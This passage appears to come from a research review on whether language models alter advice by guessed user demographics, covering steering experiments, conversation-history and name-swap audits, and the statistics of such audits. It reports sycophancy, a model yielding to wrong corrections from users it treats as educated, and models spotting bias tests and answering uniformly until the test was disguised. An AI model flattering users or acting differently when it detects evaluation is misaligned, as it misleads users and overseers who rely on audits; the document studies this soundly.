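| Random direction | no change | 85% |

The user's words were the same whichever way the experimenter steered the model, so the wording can't explain the difference. The random push makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The model rejects more than a third of valid corrections from users it treats as uneducated. It agrees with users it treats as educated almost as readily when they are wrong as when they are right, so they learn almost nothing from its agreement.

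One reader of the post objected that a coding assistant should defer more to a skilled programmer than to a novice. That seems right when a claim is hard to check, but the model could have checked this one by redoing the arithmetic. Its replies were shortest in the condition where it gave in most often, which suggests that it didn't redo the arithmetic.

The test concerns education, not gender or race. The "educated" direction also came from the artificial conversations that Garg later found easy to classify by counting words, so it may reflect a formal or technical style as well as a guess about the user's schooling. The result is good evidence that this model's guess about a user can change its answer, but it doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

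Some evidence also comes from conversations without steering. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They found that earlier conversation made models mirror a user's viewpoint more only when the models could infer that viewpoint accurately. We would expect this if a model's guess about the user changes its answer, although the guess here is about opinions, not a demographic group.

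### Real conversations before a question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether real conversations changed a model's answers to later questions. They took all 8,011 conversations in PRISM, which by their count came from 1,396 people, and placed each one before each of 534 new questions, as if the same user had gone on to ask for advice. This made about 4.3 million prompts for each of the two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The final question was worded the same for every user, so any difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation.

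The 102 medical questions each gave a symptom and how long it had lasted, then asked whether to see a doctor, go to the emergency room, treat it at home or ignore it. A doctor checked the symptoms to make sure the right answer didn't depend on the user's demographic group. The 100 salary questions described a job offer, the city, and the user's education and experience, and asked what starting salary to request. Another 100 questions covered 50 US government benefits. They gave the facts that decide eligibility, and for each benefit the correct answer was "yes" in one question and "no" in the other. The remaining questions were about legal rights (100) and politically charged facts, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent (132).

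The models could answer only with a number for salaries and with "yes" or "no" for everything else. For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers recorded the model's probabilities directly:

P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

This avoids the problem of chance variation between repeated answers. For salaries, they took one answer with the randomness setting at zero.

#### Sensitivity and consistent bias

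Kearney and colleagues report two measures, *sensitivity* and *bias*. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a model's answers differ significantly between two groups of users, in either direction. Bias is a difference in the same direction across a set of questions. If a model tells Black users to see a doctor more often than white users for a headache and less often for a sore throat, it is sensitive on both questions, but the two differences may cancel out and leave no overall bias.

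Llama 3's answers to Black and white users differed on just under half of the medical questions. In some of the five question sets, a model's answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, differed on more than half of the questions. Answers to non-binary users and men differed on around 10% to 20% of questions, but PRISM includes few non-binary people, which makes differences harder to detect.

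At the researchers' threshold (p < 0.05), about 5% of questions would count as sensitive by chance alone, so "just under half" is far above chance and 10% is closer to it. The researchers also picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. An answer that is "yes" 51% of the time is much easier to change than one that is "yes" 99% of the time, so a random sample of medical questions would probably show less sensitivity. Sensitivity also counts how many differences are significant, regardless of their size, and with thousands of conversations even a small shift in probability can be significant.

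#### Which way the answers moved

The table gives the consistent biases. White users are the comparison group for ethnicity and men for gender.

| Questions | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Both models tended to recommend care more often to non-white users, but less often to users of mixed ethnicity | Qwen3 recommended care less often to non-binary users |
| Salary | Both models suggested lower pay to non-white users, including those of mixed ethnicity | Llama 3 suggested higher pay to women, and Qwen3 to non-binary users |
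| Benefits | Weaker or less consistent than for gender | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they were eligible |
| Legal | Qwen3 gave more favorable answers to Black users and less favorable ones to users of mixed ethnicity | Llama 3 gave more favorable answers to women and non-binary users |
| Political facts | Both models gave Hispanic users more liberal answers and Black users more conservative ones | Both models gave women and non-binary users more liberal answers |

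Several of these results don't match familiar prejudices. The models did not take most non-white users' symptoms less seriously, and Llama 3 told women to ask for more money than it told men to. The lower salaries suggested to non-white users do fit a stereotype, and perhaps the benefits result does too. The benefits result could also do the most direct harm, since a woman who is told she isn't eligible may never apply. The models were also less likely to tell older users to see a doctor for the same symptoms, and suggested lower salaries to them.

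The consistent biases were small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400, or about 0.4% of a $100,000 salary. But an average can hide larger changes. A model that usually answers in round numbers could produce a $400 gap by suggesting $5,000 less in 8 conversations out of 100 and the same figure in the rest. The paper's chart for medical advice has a scale marked from −0.05 to 0.05 in log odds, and a shift of 0.05 would raise a 50% chance of recommending care to about 51%. Few people would change their plans over that. The average difference can be this small even when answers are highly sensitive to the guess, because larger differences on individual questions may point in opposite directions and cancel out.

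The statistics may also make the overall biases look more certain than they are. The analysis uses each conversation about a hundred times, once for every question in a set, but the researchers left out the term that links answers to the same user when estimating these biases. They omitted it because its estimated effect was usually tiny and including it often stopped the calculation from converging.

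The two models' biases often ran in the same direction. Across demographic groups, their medical biases correlated at 0.68 and their political biases at 0.81. On legal questions, however, the correlation was −0.52, so a group that got more favorable answers from one model tended to get less favorable ones from the other. The correlation on medical questions suggests that those biases were systematic, but it doesn't identify the cause, since both models were given the same conversations and could have responded to the same features of them.

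### What else differed between the users

Kearney and colleagues attribute the differences in medical answers to hidden inferences about users' identities, but they did not measure those inferences or test whether they changed the answers. The groups' conversations differed in other ways that could have changed the answers.

The most obvious other explanation is topic. The researchers adjusted for whether PRISM had asked participants to discuss their values, something controversial or anything they liked, but not for what they actually discussed. Black participants talked more about religion, and a long exchange about faith could make a model more likely to answer the next question conservatively, whatever the user's race. Similarly, if a user argues against gun control and the model then gives a conservative answer on another subject, it may be mirroring the user's opinion, as in Jain and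 colleagues' study, without guessing their race or gender.

Region is a more serious problem for the results on race. Most Black participants were from Africa, and most participants from Africa were Black. When estimating the effect of ethnicity, the researchers adjusted for age, gender and type of conversation but not for region. The comparison between Black and white users therefore also compares mostly African users with users from elsewhere, and it may not apply to Black Americans. For example, a user who had mentioned living in Johannesburg might get a lower salary figure for a job in Seattle because the model mixed in local pay. Regional differences may also help explain the conservative answers for Black users, which would be odd if the model were applying a stereotype about Black American voters.

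Some users also stated their identity during the conversation, so the model didn't need to guess it. The researchers kept these conversations because real users disclose such things. This is reasonable for measuring how often answers change, but it makes the cause harder to identify.

Kimi K2.6 was poor at guessing ethnicity from PRISM conversations. Llama 3 is a different model, and even poor guesses can affect an average. But if Llama 3 was similarly bad at guessing, that would make guesses about race a less likely explanation for the differences on almost half of the medical questions, and topic, region or wording a more likely one.

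These objections narrow Kearney and colleagues' main result but don't overturn it. Conversations written by different groups of people led two open models to give different answers to identical questions. That may be what matters to users, but the experiment can't establish that the models changed their answers because they had guessed who was asking. Tonneau and colleagues later reused the questions in a retest.

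Earlier research on wording dealt mainly with dialect. According to Kearney and colleagues, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed models tweets by a criminal defendant and found that the models gave harsher sentences when the tweets were in African American English than in standardized American English. The study is an important precedent, but the speaker was the defendant, not the user. Kantharuban and colleagues (2024) compared the same two dialects in requests for recommendations on where to live and which university to attend, and found no significant difference.

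### Comparing neutral answers with gendered ones

In their DAIQ audit, Panda and colleagues asked models to guess who had written neutral questions and tested whether those guesses were related to the answers. For each question, they collected a neutral answer, one conditioned on a male user and one conditioned on a female user. If the neutral answer is closer to the male version on questions the model attributes to men, and closer to the female version on those it attributes to women, the model may be personalizing its ordinary answers without saying so.

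The researchers compared answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the table, "matching" is the answer conditioned on the gender the chatbot had guessed, and "other" is the answer conditioned on the opposite gender. Cohen's *d* is the difference divided by the typical spread of the scores; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

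| Model | Guessed gender | Questions | Distance to matching answer | Distance to other answer | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Male | 157 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.486 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Female | 53 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.419 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Male | 57 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Female | 82 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.390 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Male | 105 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.280 |
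| Llama 3.3 70B | Female | 64 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.232 |

All six differences are in the same direction and statistically significant, but they are only 0.01 to 0.03. Gemini's effect on questions it attributed to men is close to zero.

The distances are also hard to interpret because Panda and colleagues give no formula with the comparison. They write that they measured "semantic similarity" but label the results as distances. The usual choice would be cosine distance, which is 0 for texts with the same meaning and about 1 for unrelated ones. A score of 0.93 would then mean that the answers had almost nothing in common, but the examples in the paper are close to paraphrases. If the scores are really similarities, where 1 means identical, then 0.93 is plausible, but the neutral answer would be more similar to the *other* gender's version and the finding would be reversed. The finding would hold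 if the scores are straight-line distances between lists of numbers representing the texts, scaled to length 1. In that case, 0.93 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.93²/2, or about 0.57, which would mean the texts are moderately similar.

GPT-4.1 mini guessed that a question about the benefits of mutual funds came from a man. Its neutral answer covered diversification, professional management and low cost, and its version for a man was much the same. The version for a woman added life goals, regular saving plans and tax benefits.

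Even if the lean is real, it may not come from a guess, because a question's topic can affect both the guess and the answer. For example, a model asked to guess the gender of a user who wants help caring for a relative may say "female". Its neutral answer will mention caregiving, and its answer for a woman may too. The two answers will then look alike even if the model made no guess while writing the neutral one. A better test would be to steer or block the guess and then ask for the neutral answer again.

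### When only the name changes

Name-swapping avoids many of the problems with PRISM because the topic and wording of the request stay the same, but it misses most of what real users reveal. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect effects of writing style or of the subjects that different groups bring up. Name-swapping also can't completely rule out that the name's own associations change the answer directly, without the chatbot guessing the user's gender or race.

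Their study covered six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. The researchers sorted real ChatGPT requests into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or identifying symptoms, which gave them about 1.1 million distinct prompts. GPT-4o then compared the answers given to users with men's and women's names and judged whether the difference was a harmful stereotype. In an early version, the researchers told GPT-4o which answer went to which gender, and it labeled nearly every difference harmful, often even after they swapped the genders. They then hid the genders and asked it to work out which answer would stereotypically go to a woman and which to a man.

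The rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on random requests for all six models, but it was higher on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2% when asked to write a story. The other five averaged below 1% on every task. A pair of answers counted only if GPT-4o judged the difference between them harmful, so a difference in career advice that looked harmless could be missed.

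The name seldom made a difference that GPT-4o rated as harmful, but when it did, the difference nearly always matched the stereotype. In GPT-4o mini's answers, reversed stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as stereotyped pairs, whereas chance alone would make the two equally common.

The rates were also about twice as high when the name came from saved memory as when it came from a profile the user had written, although results from the two methods were highly correlated and the same tasks came out worst with both. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI instructs the model that a user-written profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and should be mentioned only when directly relevant.

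The last stage of training, which rewards preferred answers, greatly reduced harmful gender stereotypes. The researchers compared four finished models with earlier versions of the same models, from before that stage, on 19 tasks chosen from those that had shown bias, including medical advice, career advice and math problems. Harmful stereotypes fell on every task, and the finished models' rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower.

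The results on race are less reliable. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but at 0.67 for stereotypes about Black users and 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users. By these ratings, racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, because a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

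The study's private prompts date from late 2023 and the first days of 2024, and newer models have replaced all six that it tested. OpenAI has kept a narrower version of the test. The user says "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian", the model greets them, and the user makes a request, such as for a fairytale. The test has over 600 such requests, chosen because GPT-4o mini gave stereotyped answers to them, and OpenAI divides the score by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking does about as well as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, or slightly better. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 is level with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the two models in between.

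This suggests that the problem has not grown as the models have become more capable, which is mildly reassuring. But the test covers only gender, and GPT-4o is still the judge. The test also uses requests that were hard for GPT-4o mini, so it may miss errors that newer models make.

### Informal tests of newer models

In August 2026 one author published small, informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 that compared what a model infers about a user with the advice it gives that user. The tests are easy to overinterpret because one person designed them, ran them and judged the results.

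The models still stereotyped fictional characters by name. When asked for stories about characters identified only by name, they gave José an income of about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when users named José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for each of them. The models gave gendered advice to a user who wrote "I am a woman", but not to one who only signed with a woman's name.

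The author also asked about chest symptoms under six names, including Greg, Jamal and Lakisha. All 40 responses took the symptoms seriously and advised getting them checked. The true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, and the sample is much too small to compare one name with another.

One test varied the user's apparent social class. Over several turns, one simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same question about salary. Gemini suggested $147,500 to the first user and $145,000 to the second, a difference of about 2%. When asked afterwards what each user already earned, Gemini estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first and about $85,000 for the second, a roughly tenfold difference. Claude showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to name a figure but pointed to Aspen and boarding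 school as clues.

So Gemini could infer a large difference in wealth and still give nearly the same salary advice. But the author asked about income only after Gemini had given the advice, so it may not have made the inference until then.

The same author had earlier steered three small open models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B, toward higher social class, and their salary recommendations rose by 141%. The two experiments used different methods, so together they don't show that small models act on stereotypes and large ones don't. Steering changes a model's activations directly, possibly much more than any conversation would. Giving the small models the Aspen conversation would make a fairer comparison.

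Style did change the newer models' answers to questions of taste. A cheerful request for a book, with an emoji and two exclamation marks, was more likely to get romance novels and romantic comedies, while a blunt request got more science fiction and thrillers. Users who wrote in a feminine style got travel suggestions that stressed safety and wellness, while those who wrote in a masculine style got adventure, surfing and nightlife, sometimes for similar destinations.

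The author suggests that training leads these models to ignore a user's apparent identity where using it would look like discrimination, as with pay or medical care, and to use it where it would pass for personalization. That fits the restaurant recommendations in OpenAI's study, but it is only a conjecture, and the book test doesn't show that the models used a guess about gender. When asked, they answered that the cheerful user was probably a woman, but they may have recommended cheerful books because the message was cheerful, whoever wrote it. Sending the same message with "I'm a man" at the end would help test this. The guess would be the more likely cause if the romance novels disappeared, and the emoji if they stayed.

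## How audits measure the effect and how they mislead

A counterfactual audit can report chance variation as bias or miss bias that exists. The choices researchers make before they see any answers largely determine which error occurs.

### Building and scoring a paired audit

Researchers first choose a cue. To test for race, they could use a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, but each also carries other information. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, includes tests that help separate the effects of gender and name. The main test changed both the patient's gender and first name. Other tests changed only the gender, so that Keisha became a man named Keisha, or only the name, replacing Keisha with Aaliyah, another Black woman's name. If changing only the name alters as many decisions as the main test, the model is probably reacting to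 names in general and not to gender.

Next, audits compare two versions of the same message to remove the variation that comes from the question itself. A question about a paper cut and one about crushing chest pain get different answers whoever asks.

Auditors then send each version of the prompt several times to measure the re-run baseline, which is how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. They count how many changes go toward less care and how many toward more, and calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the cue had no effect.

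Finally, auditors correct for the number of comparisons. An audit of four groups, three subjects and three answer formats has 36 comparisons. If there are no real differences and the tests are independent, the usual threshold of 0.05 gives a chance of 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%, of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th with *i*/36 × 0.05, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

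### A worked example

Suppose an audit sends a chatbot the same 1,000 messages about symptoms twice, first signed "Emily" and then signed "Lakisha". The chatbot recommends either seeing a doctor or treating the problem at home.

| | Lakisha: see a doctor | Lakisha: treat at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Emily: see a doctor** | 560 | 70 |
| **Emily: treat at home** | 50 | 320 |

When the researchers replace "Emily" with a Black-sounding name, the advice changes for 70 + 50 = 120 of the 1,000 messages. But 90 answers also change when they resend the "Emily" messages unchanged, so most of the 12% that a headline might attribute to the name is random variation in the chatbot's answers.

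The headline also doesn't show which name gets less care more often. Lakisha gets less care than Emily in 70 cases and more in 50, a net loss of 20. The chatbot sends Emily to a doctor 63% of the time and Lakisha 61%, a gap of 2 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether a gap like this could be chance. It uses only the 120 changed answers. If the name had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the test measures how far 70 to 50 is from an even split:

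χ² = (70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) = 400 / 120 ≈ 3.33

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, or about 0.08 by an exact calculation with 120 coin tosses. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, but it doesn't show that the chatbot treats the two names alike, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 4 points. With 4,000 messages and the same proportions, the split would be 280 to 200 and the p-value about 0.0003.

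### How often models disagree with themselves

The number of changed answers is a poor measure of bias even after subtracting the re-run baseline. Suppose that for one message the chatbot recommends a doctor with probability *p* to Emily and *q* to Lakisha. Two runs of Emily's message disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of Lakisha's with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). As Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show, the expected rate of changes after a swap is

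swap rate = average of the two re-run rates + (*q* − *p*)²

Audits that compare how often an answer changes when the name is swapped with how often it changes when the same prompt is re-run can make a name's effect look small. If the chatbot recommends a doctor to Emily 90% of the time and to Lakisha 80%, two runs of the same prompt will differ 18% of the time for Emily and 32% for Lakisha, an average of 25%. A run for Emily and a run for Lakisha will differ 26% of the time. The ten-point difference in recommendations adds only one point because the gap between the swap rate and the average re-run rate is the square of that difference (0.10² = 0.01).

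An audit can miss an effect completely if it measures the baseline by re-running only one version of the message. If a chatbot answers yes 50% of the time for Emily and 70% of the time for Lakisha, swapping the names changes the answer half the time. Re-running Emily's message also changes the answer half the time, so the name appears to have no effect despite the 20-point gap.

In the invented audit, if the re-run baseline is 9% for both names, the remaining 3% is the average squared effect of the name, and its square root is about 17 percentage points. The name might therefore substantially raise the probability of a referral for some messages and lower it for others, with the changes nearly canceling out on average. Part of the 3% could also be due to chance. To find out, the researchers would have to send the same messages many times under both names.

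Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often models acting as clinical agents, which make a series of decisions about a patient described to them, give different answers when nothing in the case changes. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each to establish this baseline. For their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, answers differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for escalating a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, a judgment for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the maker nor the known size of a model predicted it. A baseline from one model or decision is therefore of little use for another. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) applies the same kind of check to pain treatment.

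Researchers often set a model's randomness (its "temperature") to zero instead. This eliminated the disagreement in three of the four small models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but answers from a model they accessed online still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons. A zero temperature can also exaggerate an effect. If a name lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, a model that always gives its most likely answer switches from "yes" to "no" every time, while the ordinary, random version answers "yes" only slightly less often.

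### Rewording as a second baseline

Re-running a message shows how much the answer varies when the text stays the same, but a name swap also changes the text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that researchers should compare the swap with a harmless rewording. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence instead.

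They then reanalyzed an earlier study that had found two Llama models sensitive to gender and writing style in 100 medical cases. They compared each edit with paraphrases that changed about as much text, because heavier rewording changes more answers. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for exclamations and words like "really" in the smaller model, and none for gender. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 stood out against re-runs of the original prompt, but only 2 of those 14 also stood out against paraphrases, so re-runs alone would have been too lenient a baseline.

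Comparing a demographic edit with a paraphrase may be too strict a test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase can change the meaning of a medical case, so the demographic edit has to change answers more to stand out. Comparing only the amount of change also ignores its direction. Rewordings tend to shift answers both ways and cancel out over many messages, whereas a name might shift them the same way every time.

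Another of their experiments shows why the direction of a change matters. They asked Qwen3-32B whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man to a woman lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 38%. Few answers changed because the model usually favored one answer strongly.

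### Four ways to signal the same race

Kearney and colleagues signaled identity through earlier conversations. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used the same questions about health, salaries and legal rights to test whether other cues lead to the same conclusions. The researchers expanded 501 questions to 14,440 by varying symptoms, jobs and cities, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million prompts. In every prompt, the user is the person asking for advice.

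They used four cues for Black and white Americans:

- **Names:** a saved memory such as "User name is Tyrone", with names from three published lists.
- **Explicit labels:** a saved memory such as "User is a Black male".
- **Dialect:** the question itself in African American English, translated by GPT-5 nano and reviewed by a native speaker. "I have had tremors for a week" became "I been having tremors for a week".
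- **Conversation history:** a real conversation with a Black or white user, taken from PRISM or a similar collection and placed before the question.

For every question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without any cue. They then correlated these changes across questions, where 1 means that two sets of changes rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation was about 0.98 between Black and white users under the same cue, but only about 0.66 between different cues for users of the same race. Dialect differed most from the other cues, with a correlation of about 0.49.

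The correlation of 0.98 suggests that much of a cue's effect has nothing to do with race. Adding a saved memory changes the prompt whether the name in it is Tyrone or Greg, and a long conversation changes it far more. But the correlation doesn't prove that the models treat Black and white users alike, because it would still be perfect if a model recommended a doctor five percentage points less often to Black users on every question.

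The gaps between Black and white users also depended on the cue. They were mostly close to zero with names and conversation histories but often larger with dialect and explicit labels. GPT-5.2's legal advice favored Black users with some cues and white users with others. A conclusion based on one cue disagreed with the overall pattern for the same model and subject about a third of the time for race and just under a quarter of the time for gender.

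Chance doesn't explain the differences between cues. The researchers re-ran a sample of GPT-5.2's prompts five times. GPT-5.2 told users to seek care in 72% to 92% of cases, depending on the cue, while the average for any one cue had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points across runs.

#### Whether the model recognizes the cue

The results are inconsistent partly because models often fail to connect a cue with a race. Tonneau and colleagues gave each model the same prompts and told it to guess the user's race, allowing "Unknown" only if there was no signal at all. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the prompt contained a Black cue.

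| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names (range over three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Conversation history (range over two collections) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Some of the names are weak cues to race for people too. One list of names associated with Black Americans includes Jackson, Naomi and Wanda. If an audit finds no racial gap with such names, the model may not have inferred the users' race at all. The figures can't confirm this, since a model's activations can encode information that is missing from its answers to direct questions.

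#### The guess, the cue and the reading level

To separate these influences, Tonneau and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others fixed:

answer = *a* + *b*₁ × guessed Black + *b*₂ × cued Black + *b*₃ × reading grade

The term *a* is different for each question, so the regression compares answers to the same question. The reading grade uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of US schooling a reader needs.

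In health advice, Llama was about 5 points more likely to recommend care when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed white. A Black cue added 0.4 points once the regression accounted for the guess. In salary advice, guessing Black rather than white raised the suggested salary by about $600, and a Black cue raised it by about $170. The researchers also controlled for features such as length, sentence structure and politeness. With those controls, the guess had a larger effect than the cue in all three models wherever the guess had a clear effect, but its effect on Llama's legal advice was no longer clear.

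Separately, each additional grade of reading level made Llama about 1.25 points less likely to recommend care. Adding a conversation history raised the reading level by about five grades, which corresponds to a drop of about 6 points for users of any race, as large as the effect of the guess.

The regression is consistent with a model's guess changing its advice, but the researchers did not manipulate the guess, so the wording may also have changed the advice directly. This is a particular concern with explicit labels, because a model may treat a label as a request to take race into account. Llama identified as Black nearly all Black users who had a label and few who didn't, so "guessed Black" partly means "had an explicit label".

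### Six cues and seven models

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found a similar problem across a wider range of tasks. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and several sizes of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on 1,666 questions about matters such as health, benefits, salaries and personal disputes. To signal age, gender or race, they put a name or an explicit statement in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the user's message. Alternatively, they used a conversation history written by a person or a model.

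Weeber and colleagues found that answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, while Tonneau and colleagues reported 0.66, but the two figures measure different things and aren't directly comparable. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves. Under any cue, a question about a serious symptom gets a "yes" far more often than one about a trivial symptom, and this raises the correlation. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the answer given without a cue, which removes this agreement and leaves only what the cue changed.

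Whether the researchers found a difference between groups depended heavily on the cue. There were 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race:

| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Conversation history written by a person | 9 of 24 |
| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

A researcher using only names would have concluded that these models hardly distinguish between groups, while one using only explicit statements would have concluded that they nearly always do. Conversation histories are the most realistic of the six cues, but no other cue was a reliable substitute. Another cue produced exactly the same differences between groups as conversation histories in only two of the nine combinations.

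These counts don't measure how large the differences are, and with over ten million responses, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Weeber and colleagues also used only five conversations for each group and didn't match their topics. Some of the nine differences may therefore come from what those few people happened to discuss.

### An audit with its main test fixed in advance

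An audit's result can depend on how researchers ask for a decision, as well as on the cue. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time and penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. Its prompts describe job applicants, borrowers and patients, so it doesn't test how models treat the person typing.

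The researchers wrote 12 profiles for each field and made 40 versions of each, using a different name associated with Black, white, Hispanic or Asian men or women. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked it in a group of four.

Before collecting any data, the researchers committed to their main test, which was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants reversed between rating and ranking. This kept them from searching the results for a striking gap and presenting it as the one they had set out to test. They found no reversal. The difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

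| Field | Rating gap, Black minus white (95% interval) | Smallest ranking gap the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.074 positions |
| Lending | +0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074) | 0.132 positions |
| Triage | +0.003 points (−0.015 to 0.021) | 0.232 positions |

The lending result narrowly misses significance. Its interval implies a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, which would be convincing for a single test, but the smallest of 36 p-values must be 0.0014 or lower. Together with the similar figure for hiring, the result suggests that these models may rate Black applicants very slightly higher, so "no significant difference" is accurate but should not be shortened to "no difference."

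#### Showing that an effect is small

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out a gap of a chosen size, called the margin. Researchers conclude that the true gap is smaller than the margin only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. For ranking, the margin was 0.067 positions, the largest gap in the charity benchmark. The first hiring sample was too small to rule out a gap of that size, so the researchers added 12,000 ranked applications after seeing the result. The larger sample ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black applicants. For lending and triage, the ranking tests were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the margin.

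They also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to see whether the analysis would find them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. But it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero, and the dispute is about gaps of that size.

#### When the model recognizes the test

The ranking test was informative only when the researchers disguised its purpose. When the four applications were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. When asked what these requests were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore mixed applications of different quality, and the models then described only 2% of the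 requests that way.

The order of the applications mattered at least as much as race appeared to. The first applicant on the list gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic gap in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The data can't establish which effect is larger. If an audit happened to list white applicants first more often, the order effect would look like a preference for them. Balancing the order prevents this.

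Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake in a side test with reworded instructions. Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 rating points, but their names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the rewording changed the racial gap by only 0.01 points.

### What a null result can rule out

A null result can rule out effects above a certain size for the models, cue and question format tested. In the hiring decisions, for example, Black applicants were 0.2 percentage points less likely than white applicants to be shortlisted, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. This rules out an average penalty of more than about half a percentage point for those five models and those names.

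Vohra and Ravikiran's null results don't exclude a penalty for applicants whose race the model learns in another way. They took their names from the same database as one of Tonneau and colleagues' lists, and GPT-5.2 recognized few of the Black-associated first names on that list. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't check how well their own five models recognized the groups from the names, so weak cues may account for some of the null results.

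The average effect can also be zero because effects on different questions cancel out. Neither McNemar's test nor an equivalence test on the average would pick this up. Auditors need repeated answers to each question, or separate results for each kind of complaint, to detect such effects.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Most of these audits allowed the model to answer only with "yes", "no" or a number. This makes answers easy to compare, but it hides much of what a user would read. Suppose a chatbot tells both Emily and Lakisha to see a doctor about chest pain. It tells Emily to go today, lists the warning signs of a heart attack and suggests what to say at the hospital. It tells Lakisha to book an appointment if the pain continues. Such an audit would record "yes" twice, although the second answer could delay Lakisha's care by several days.

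Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that their format leaves out tone, style of explanation and safety warnings. Weeber and colleagues included one open-ended task, 166 requests for help with writing about political issues, and found few differences between groups. But they used a model to score the texts only for political stance, so the scores would not have shown whether an answer was colder or less detailed.

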